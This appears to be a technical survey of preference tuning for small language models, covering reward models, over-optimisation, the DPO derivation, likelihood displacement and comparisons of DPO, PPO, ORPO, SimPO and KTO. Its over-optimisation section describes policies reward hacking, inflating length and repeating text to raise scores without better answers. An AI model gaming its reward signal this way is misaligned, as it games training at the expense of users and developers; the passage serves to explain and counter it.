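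Their explanation is that the effect of an error depends on how likely the policy is to write the answer. In their simplified mathematical model, an answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's average score. Suppose the Norwegian policy writes the idiomatic line 10% of the time and the clumsy one 30%, and that the correct scores are 1.0 for the idiomatic line, 0.8 for the clumsy one and −1 for everything else. The average score is then −0.26, so the clumsy line grows at a rate of 0.3 × 1.06 = 0.32 and the idiomatic line at only 0.1 × 1.26 = 0.13. Perfectly accurate scores would at first push the policy mainly towards the clumsy line, where it could stay for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the clumsy line −1 would push the policy directly towards the idiomatic one. An error on an answer that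 the policy almost never writes would make hardly any difference.

Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy was a weak guide to PPO results when they trained one 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. With reward models built from the policy's own line of models, its average levelled off near 60.3, the score DPO achieved on similar preference data. This held whether the reward model scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark. Higher-scoring reward models built from a different fine-tuned version of Llama gave clearly worse results.

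### Trained reward model or prompted judge

A judge needs no preference data, and a developer can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt. But it must generate a verdict, often after some written reasoning, while a reward model produces its score in a single pass through the network. The single pass is a large advantage for a job like scoring 1.28 million answers. Reward models also produce fewer ties.

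On general tests, a good small reward model is at least as accurate as many much larger judges. In Malik and colleagues' results, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 84.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. Reasoning models did better on hard questions with definite answers. On JudgeBench, a test built from such questions, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 80.0% for the same reward model, 59.8% for GPT-4o and 86.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. All these judges are now old. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), judges given better evaluation guidelines gained more than 10% on RewardBench 2.

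The choice between a judge and a reward model depends partly on what the developer wants to reward. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compared a judge that used learned criteria with a reward model from the Skywork series. The judge was right 81.9% of the time on whether answers followed precise instructions, against 64.1% for the reward model. On safety, the reward model, which had been trained on dedicated safety data, scored 96.7% against the judge's 72.4%. A judge is therefore better for requirements that a developer can put into words, and a reward model for preferences that are easier to show through examples. A short program is better than either for a rule such as "answer in under 100 words".

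### How accurate small reward models are

New reward models are still usually compared with the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, released in July 2025. Its models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 26 million preference pairs with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent, with an earlier Skywork model in the last row for comparison.

| Starting model | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
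|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26 million | 61.3 | 54.8 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26 million | 64.3 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26 million | 68.3 | 59.7 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 million | 74.7 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26 million | 75.5 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26 million | 78.2 | 70.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 million | 84.1 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 million | 86.5 | 93.5 | 83.4 |
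| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 80,000 | 71.8 | 49.3 | 62.9 |

Most RewardBench 2 questions require picking the one good answer among four, so guessing would score 25%. The other two tests use pairs, so guessing would score 50%. In RM-Bench, the better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, and the worse answer has it in hard pairs. The smallest model is right on 90.3% of the easy pairs and 54.8% of the hard ones, so it has evidently learned more about presentation than substance. The training data also matter. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model trained on an open Skywork set scored 87.6% on easy pairs and 42.4% on hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

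More data helped only after careful selection. In an early version of the project, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unselected preference pairs did not improve on their starting model. About 290,000 selected pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Newer designs have narrowed the gap with large judges but have not clearly displaced the Skywork series. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one model writes reasoning before a second gives the score, and together they match or beat systems of 27 to 70 billion parameters. Among the conventional reward models compared in *Skill-RM* (2026), the Llama-based Skywork model came first, averaging 85.6% over three benchmarks.

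A smaller reward model from the same series may be good enough for training. In *PoEM* (2026), the best single smaller Skywork model accounted for 84% of the variation in the 8-billion-parameter model's scores among answers to the same prompt. Policies trained against the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models also raised the larger model's score as much as training directly against it would have. These results measure agreement within one family with shared training data, so the smaller models may share the larger one's mistakes.

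### Over-optimisation

Once a policy has learned what a reward model overrates, the score can keep rising while the answers get no better, or get worse. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Part of the problem arises whenever answers are selected by an imperfect measure. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 above the average, but its true quality will be only about 1.25 above the average. Choosing from more answers would still improve quality, though by less than the increase in scores. Quality falls when the errors are systematic, for example if every extra paragraph raises the score even after readers have lost patience.

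Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much true improvement a given amount of preference data can support. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain $\Delta$ is limited by

$$\Delta \le \sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ the KL divergence from the starting policy, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving the policy further helps only until $K$ reaches the logarithm on the right. Beyond that point, the data support no further improvement, and more optimisation risks exploiting errors. The limit rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37% if $p$ is 1 and by 84% if $p$ is 0.01.

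The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on these comparisons and then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The highest true gain followed the predicted curve closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest model, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to the data fitted badly. The experiment selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

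Longer answers are the best-documented symptom in actual training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3 8B with GRPO against a reward model doubled its average answer length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that scaled down the reward of longer answers kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra length was unnecessary. According to *What Broke & Why*, averaging the loss over tokens can also favour long correct answers over short ones, so the reward model isn't always the cause.

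Repetition is another symptom. Santacroce and colleagues trained models on StackExchange questions, where the answers with the most votes were also longer on average, and two of their three PPO variants learned to repeat themselves. The scores can also come from a language model acting as a judge. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Qwen3 4B graded stories against a list of criteria and was trained on those grades. Its repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and strings of stray symbols appeared in the text. When the training instead compared stories in pairs and gradually introduced the criteria, the repetition score fell to 7.52.

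The KL penalty is the standard defence. *What Broke & Why* recommends a coefficient of at least 0.005, and Malik and colleagues used 0.05. Early stopping can't rely on the training score, which may look good throughout, so *What Broke & Why* advises watching a separate judge that plays no part in training. It reports that the judge's scores usually start to fall between steps 50 and 150 while the reward holds steady or climbs. The developer can then go back to the checkpoint that the judge scored highest.

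A third defence is to score one batch of answers and train on the fixed labels, as DPO normally does. The policy never receives a score for new text, so it can't keep learning from new answers that the reward model overrates. It still learns any bias in the pairs. Aouad and colleagues also cite earlier work in which DPO-style training made models better and then worse as they moved away from the starting policy. A fixed batch is still the safer choice for a small team with an imperfect reward model, because people can inspect the pairs before training.

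### Whether to train one's own

There is a strong case against a small team training its own reward model for general use in English. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, and their best 8-billion-parameter model, trained on about 350,000 preference pairs, scored 72.8% on RewardBench 2. The open Skywork model of the same size scores 84.1%, and a small team is unlikely to close that gap with its own labels. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adding pairs selected by a language model alone improved a reward model by 0.1 points. Pairs that people checked using only the conversation improved it by 0.4 points, and pairs that people checked with detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools improved it by 3.2.

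Training a new reward model makes the most sense when the open ones reward the wrong thing. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences specific to individual users, Skywork models of 1 to 8 billion parameters were right only 61% to 72% of the time. *CRISP* (2026) trained its own reward models from Qwen3 0.6B and 4B to score cultural propriety, using two passes over the data in batches of 32 pairs. Models this small are fairly easy to train, and obtaining the labels is harder.

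Malik and colleagues found that reward models worked badly in live reinforcement learning with PPO when they came from a different family than the policy, the model being tuned. They therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own starting model. They tested only one policy, and the mismatch may matter less for offline uses. The open reward model in *CROCO* came from a different family than the models it helped to tune, and the resulting preference pairs still improved those models.

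A developer can also combine the two approaches. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) had models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters write pairs of answers, which an open Skywork model or a small commercial judge labelled. It then trained a new reward model, initialized from the supervised policy, on between 43,000 and 278,000 of these pairs. This matches the reward model to the policy without human labels, but the new model inherits the errors of the labelling model.

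A small test can often show whether a developer needs to train a new reward model or can use an open one. The developer has people compare about 300 pairs of the language model's answers and counts how often the open reward model agrees with them. At 75% agreement, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If the reward model agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another, training a new one would help little. If it does much worse, the developer can read the disagreements to see whether the problem is length, style or a preference that the open model never learned.

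## Direct preference optimisation and its variants

DPO needs no separate reward model, so a developer does not have to choose between using an open one and training a new one. Instead of a reward model's scores, it uses the policy's own probabilities relative to those of the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the full RLHF objective, and the assumptions in that derivation explain much of what can go wrong with DPO.

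### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Full RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the average score minus the price of moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Writing out the KL divergence, dividing by $-\beta$ and gathering everything into one logarithm turns this into

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

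This would be a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all possible answers. Dividing the denominator by its sum, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper distribution. The division changes the objective only by $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is

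$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The score is therefore $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Putting the ratios into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

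$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The Norwegian example confirms the algebra. At $\beta = 1$, full RLHF multiplied the odds of the idiomatic line over the clumsy one by 4.5. The natural logarithm of 4.5 is about 1.5, which is the difference between the two lines' scores.

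The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)\big].$$

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly, as in reward-model training. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the model could degenerate.

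### What β does

In DPO, $\beta$ converts changes in log-probability into strength of preference. Suppose nine out of ten Norwegians prefer "sees neste gang". The loss is then lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.9$, at a margin $m$ of about 2.2. At $\beta = 1$, the policy reaches this margin by shifting the odds between the two lines ninefold, from 1:3 to 3:1. At $\beta = 0.1$, it has to shift them by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

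Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so the chosen answer wins every recorded comparison. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy moves. Two small changes to the loss give it a finite target. Conservative DPO assumes that some share of the labels is wrong, and with a share of 10% the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) penalises the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$.

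Lambert points out another difference from reinforcement learning. PPO measures the KL penalty on fresh answers throughout training, and some systems adjust its strength as they go. DPO never measures how far the policy has moved on anything outside the dataset, so the data and the chosen $\beta$ determine the final distance.

### When the good answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so very different outcomes can have the same loss. The table shows two such outcomes for $\beta = 0.1$, with percentages for the Norwegian policy.

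| | Change in log-probability, chosen / rejected | Margin | Loss | "Sees neste gang" | "Jeg vil se deg neste gang" | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Outcome A | +2 / −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 73.9% | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| Outcome B | −1 / −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 3.7% | 0.1% | 96.2% |

The developer wanted outcome A. In outcome B, the idiomatic line is about a third as likely as before, and nearly all the probability has moved to answers that nobody compared. IPO would not prevent outcome B, because both outcomes reach its target gap, which is exactly 5 at $\beta = 0.1$.

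Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024). It does no harm if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted probability towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

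Training on a preference pair can make an unrelated or opposite word more likely because of how a model represents words. The model's last layer compares an internal vector with a stored vector for each token, and training moves the internal vector along the difference between the vectors of the pair's two tokens. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes that shared part, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

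For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2,$$

where $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the vectors that the model produces while reading the chosen and the rejected answer. They trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, while in the low-scoring groups the chosen answers gained. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often the longer one.

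The Norwegian pair has both features: its answers mean the same thing, and the rejected one is longer. Pairs that teach fluency are typically like this, so they may be especially prone to displacement. However, the experiments used English data, and the displaced probability might simply shift to other idiomatic ways of saying goodbye.

Displacement clearly did harm in a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, who had two chat models write pairs of answers to unsafe requests and then trained them with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Yet the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also affects test data, where both chosen and rejected answers lost probability.

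One remedy is to remove the pairs whose answers are too similar. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Another is to add a supervised term, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$, to the loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the total loss would be 0.3 lower for outcome A than for outcome B, so training would favour A. In the safety experiment, the added term also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. The supervised term is still the more realistic choice for a team with 2,000 pairs from native speakers, which can hardly discard 85% of them.

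Anchored preference optimisation (APO), a third option, gives the chosen and rejected answers separate terms in the loss, so the training update for each depends on how far that answer's own probability has moved from the reference model. Whatever the loss, developers should record the chosen answers' log-probability during training as well as the margin between chosen and rejected answers. Lambert shows a run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin grew steadily while the chosen answers became less likely. A small drop in the chosen answers' log-probability is not necessarily a problem, because DPO often improves general chat models despite it.

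### The claim that DPO equals full RLHF

DPO and full RLHF should produce the same policy from the same comparisons if the assumptions behind DPO's derivation hold. The policy must be able to reach the exact optimum, preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the data must cover the answers the policy will give, but each of these assumptions can fail.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the formula for the best policy holds when the search covers every possible policy. A real network can represent only some of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which this matters. Three answers have true scores of 2, 3 and 1 and start out equally likely. The policy has a single adjustable number, and raising it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.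 If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the number because the first answer is better than the third, even though this makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. At $\beta = 10$, the average true score drops from 2.00 to 1.97. Reinforcement learning with the true scores would have lowered the number instead.

The labels in this case follow Bradley–Terry perfectly and are unlimited, so neither cleaner data nor more of it would help. The example shows only that the problem can occur, and a language model has far more than one adjustable parameter. Gopalan and colleagues also report that in language-model experiments, AuxDPO, their version with extra variables in the loss, matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

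Full RLHF depends on a reward model, which may also be too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, proved that full RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can learn the true scores but the policy cannot represent the best answers. When only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. When both are limited, either method can do better. The same pattern appeared in their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, where RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model. An adapter also restricts the policy, so one with a very low rank could in principle put DPO at a disadvantage.

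Shi and colleagues also argue that DPO needs more data than a reward model does. A reward model only has to judge complete answers, whereas a policy has to learn, at every token, how good the likely continuations are. In a constructed task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the score, the error of a suitably constrained reward model shrinks like $k\log d/n$ with $n$ comparisons, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. Ordinary reward models lack that constraint, so the real gap is probably smaller. But in tests with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, a trained reward model also learned the preferences better than DPO when data were scarce.

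The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a single score. It can't represent a group of readers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it doesn't clearly distinguish readers who like formal Norwegian from those who don't. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) explains that IPO doesn't use a score for each answer. These limitations are not a reason to choose full RLHF, though, because the reward model in RLHF normally relies on the same assumption.

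Poor coverage of the policy's answers is the most practical of the three problems. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate it with three answers to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO reaches its lowest loss whenever the second answer has probability zero, even if the policy gives the third a probability of 0.9. PPO can't produce such a policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for giving any probability to an answer that the reference model never gives. Real models never assign exactly zero, but a milder version of the problem appeared in a test with eight prompts and eight answers, where DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in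 Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), such an answer gets no preference signal, so its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other answers.

### DPO against PPO, 2023 to 2024

The first comparisons favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they chose the DPO summary 58% of the time.

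Two larger studies in 2024 ranked PPO above DPO. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a public set of dialogue preferences and had GPT-4 compare the results. PPO won 42% of the comparisons against DPO, tied 28% and lost 30%, a win rate of 56% when ties count as half a win. On a safety dataset, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time when the starting model had learned from unrelated examples. Supervised tuning on the dataset's own safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%, while PPO reached 99.5% without that step. The coverage problem therefore occurs in practice, and supervised tuning on the chosen answers reduces it.

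Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the more careful comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on each of five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average over a broad set of tests. It was 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method, with average scores after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

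Shi and colleagues attribute the very different early results partly to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one of the original tests, on writing positive film reviews, DPO beat PPO even when PPO received the true scores. PPO's settings probably mattered too. In a programming test by Xu and colleagues, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory problems after supervised tuning but 18.0% after basic PPO. Larger batches and two other adjustments raised PPO's result to 44.4%.

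At 7 billion parameters, even the adjusted PPO did not help with these problems. The model trained with it solved 29.4%, compared with 30.0% for supervised tuning alone and 20.9% for a version of DPO that used newly generated answers. PPO had an advantage in this test only in the larger models.

### Offline and online training since 2025

The 2024 comparisons of DPO and PPO mixed two differences, because PPO uses a different loss and also trains on answers that the current policy has just written. Online DPO separates the two by keeping the DPO loss but replacing the fixed dataset. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected ones. The policy takes a training step on these pairs and then writes new answers. Unlike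 ordinary DPO, this method needs a reward model, but it does not need a critic. Iterative DPO works in longer rounds, each with a large batch of new pairs and usually with the latest model as the new reference.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well and that both clearly beat offline DPO, on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Most of the difference seems to come from training on freshly generated answers. A semi-online version, which updated the answer-writing copy of the model less often, came close to the fully online methods, so a small team could generate answers in batches with little loss in performance.

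*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) offers a different explanation for the success of iterative DPO. In controlled experiments, a key reason was the separate preference model that labels the new pairs. Zhang's offline alternative first trains such a model on the existing pairs, then trains the policy on the probabilities it estimates instead of the original yes-or-no labels. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that separate reward models learn more from few comparisons. For a language with only a few thousand labelled pairs, Zhang's method would be worth trying before any online training.

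Online DPO can also do worse than offline DPO. *CROCO* compares the two using the same open reward model, which came from outside the policy's family. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied more. The paper attributes the difference to over-optimisation, which a fixed set of labels limits. Picking pairs from 16 answers per prompt, rather than the 64 in the usual *CROCO* recipe, may also have held back the online run. Still, the result suggests that online DPO is worth the extra work only with a reward model that suits the policy.

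Offline DPO is still in use. Lambert lists several models from the second half of 2025 that used DPO or a close variant, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2. In Lambert's view, DPO can produce a good model, but laboratories with enough engineers can get higher peak performance from other methods.

### ORPO, SimPO and KTO

Most other variants remove something that DPO needs or change the kind of data it accepts.

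| Method | Training data | Separate supervised stage | Reference model | Main change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Yes | Yes | None |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | No | No | Adds a preference term to the supervised loss |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | Yes | No | Averages log-probability over tokens and requires a minimum lead |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Usually | Yes | Compares each answer with a baseline |
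| Online DPO | Prompts and a scorer | Yes | Yes | Makes new pairs from the current policy |

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised and preference tuning in one stage. Its loss, as Lambert gives it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_c)}{\text{odds}(y_r)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

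The first part of ORPO's loss is ordinary supervised tuning on the chosen answer. The second penalises the model more when the rejected answer has the better odds. For the Norwegian policy, which gives the chosen answer a probability of 10% and the rejected answer 30%, the odds are 0.11 and 0.43, and the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 1.58. If training swapped the two probabilities, the penalty would fall to 0.23. The supervised part always raises the chosen answer's probability, which helps protect against displacement. However, ORPO has no reference model to limit drift, and every example answer must be paired with a rejected one.

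Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) keeps the separate supervised stage but drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. SimPO divides by length because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.5, answers of 20 and 200 tokens get the same SimPO score, although the longer one is far less likely. Dropping the reference model saves memory, but the saving is smaller for developers who train an adapter, because they can switch it off to recover the reference model. The loss also has no term that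 keeps the policy close to its starting point, so developers have to limit drift with a low learning rate and a short run.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) does not need pairs. Each example is one answer that somebody has marked as good or bad, and training maximises the value

$$v = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z)\big) & \text{for a good answer,}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(z-\rho)\big) & \text{for a bad one,}\end{cases} \qquad \rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

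The baseline $z$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model on average. Developers can also give good and bad answers different weights. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. It suits services that collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers, which may be the only feedback available in a smaller language. These ratings contain less information than direct comparisons, since users may rate the same answer differently.

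The choice among pair-based losses may matter little for small models. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with several of them in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*. AlpacaEval win rates were 34.4% for DPO, 34.0% for APO and 34.6% for a version of DPO that ignores a pair once its margin is large enough. The best result, 36.0%, came from their own loss. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so none of these differences is convincing. Lambert likewise considers the algorithm far less important than the base model and the data. A developer can therefore choose according to the available data and model, using DPO for pairs and a model that has already had supervised tuning, ORPO for pairs and a base model, and KTO for single ratings.

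## How much preference tuning adds to small models

The gain from preference tuning is the difference between a model after that stage and the same model just before it, provided the supervised tuning was good. The well-known comparison of InstructGPT with the untuned GPT-3 doesn't isolate this gain, because it also includes the effect of supervised tuning. If a developer stops supervised tuning too early, almost any further training will help, and some of the gain measured after preference tuning could also have come from more example answers.

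### The gain at 4 billion parameters

The most detailed measurements are in English. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. They first trained each base model on 1.9 million example answers for two passes, then applied DPO for one pass over about 259,000 preference pairs from the open Olmo 3 project. They repeated the DPO stage with at least nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for every model, and up to 18 for some.

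They scored the results on seven fixed benchmarks and four chat tests in which a language model judges the answers. One chat test produces an Elo rating, the scale that chess players use. A model rated $D$ points above another should win a comparison with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

At 4 billion parameters, DPO added 176 Elo points to the supervised checkpoint, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons against it. But the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, and the worst ones scored below the checkpoint. If the 176-point gain came from the best setting, the worst was about 119 points below the checkpoint and would win only a third of comparisons against it.

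A 73% win rate is a large gain for a model that had already seen 1.9 million example answers. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with only one random seed, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. The Elo rating also doesn't correct for answer length. The main judge was itself a Qwen model, although a Gemma judge ranked the 4-billion-parameter settings almost identically.

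The paper never mentions adapters, and its set-up suggests full fine-tuning, in which all the weights are trained. The learning rates were around 0.000001, which is typical of that method. For models of 4 billion parameters and more, the training software split the weights and optimiser data across eight data-centre graphics cards, which would hardly be necessary for an adapter. Adapters usually need learning rates about ten times higher, so these would probably be too low for developers training one.

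### Why good settings are hard to find

Mahadik and colleagues found that choosing the settings with the lowest loss on 1,300 held-out preference pairs worked poorly on chat tests. They measured regret, where 0 means that the method picked the best available setting and 1 that it picked the worst. The average regret on the chat tests was 0.62, and at 0.6 billion parameters the method picked the worst setting.

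Losses at different values of $\beta$ aren't comparable, because $\beta$ enters the loss directly. Even among runs with the same $\beta$, the correlation between a low loss and good overall results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model's size. Likelihood displacement may be part of the reason, since the loss can fall even while the chosen answers become less likely.

The table shows how well three possible shortcuts worked for the Qwen3 models. The first two columns of results are rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings of the settings and −1 means reversed ones. The last column is the regret from using the best settings for the Olmo pairs on UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset.

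| Model size | Lower validation loss and better chat results | Agreement between the two judges | Regret on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −0.19 | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 4 billion | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 8 billion | 0.16 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 0.47 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine shared settings for UltraFeedback was the worst for the Olmo pairs, and vice versa. The larger models did best with a higher learning rate and a higher $\beta$ on UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback lasted only 469 steps, compared with about 2,031 for the Olmo pairs, so the higher rate may partly have made up for the shorter training.

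Searching for settings on a small model and reusing the result on a larger one is also risky. The chat rankings of the settings were similar at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and fairly similar among the three larger models, but the rankings for the two smaller models all correlated negatively with those for the three larger ones. The setting that did best across all eleven tests at 1.7 billion parameters was almost the worst at 4 billion. On the chat tests, the best learning rate was 0.000008 for the smallest model and 0.0000004 for the three largest. Rankings also differed between model families at similar sizes, with the nine settings falling in nearly opposite orders for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

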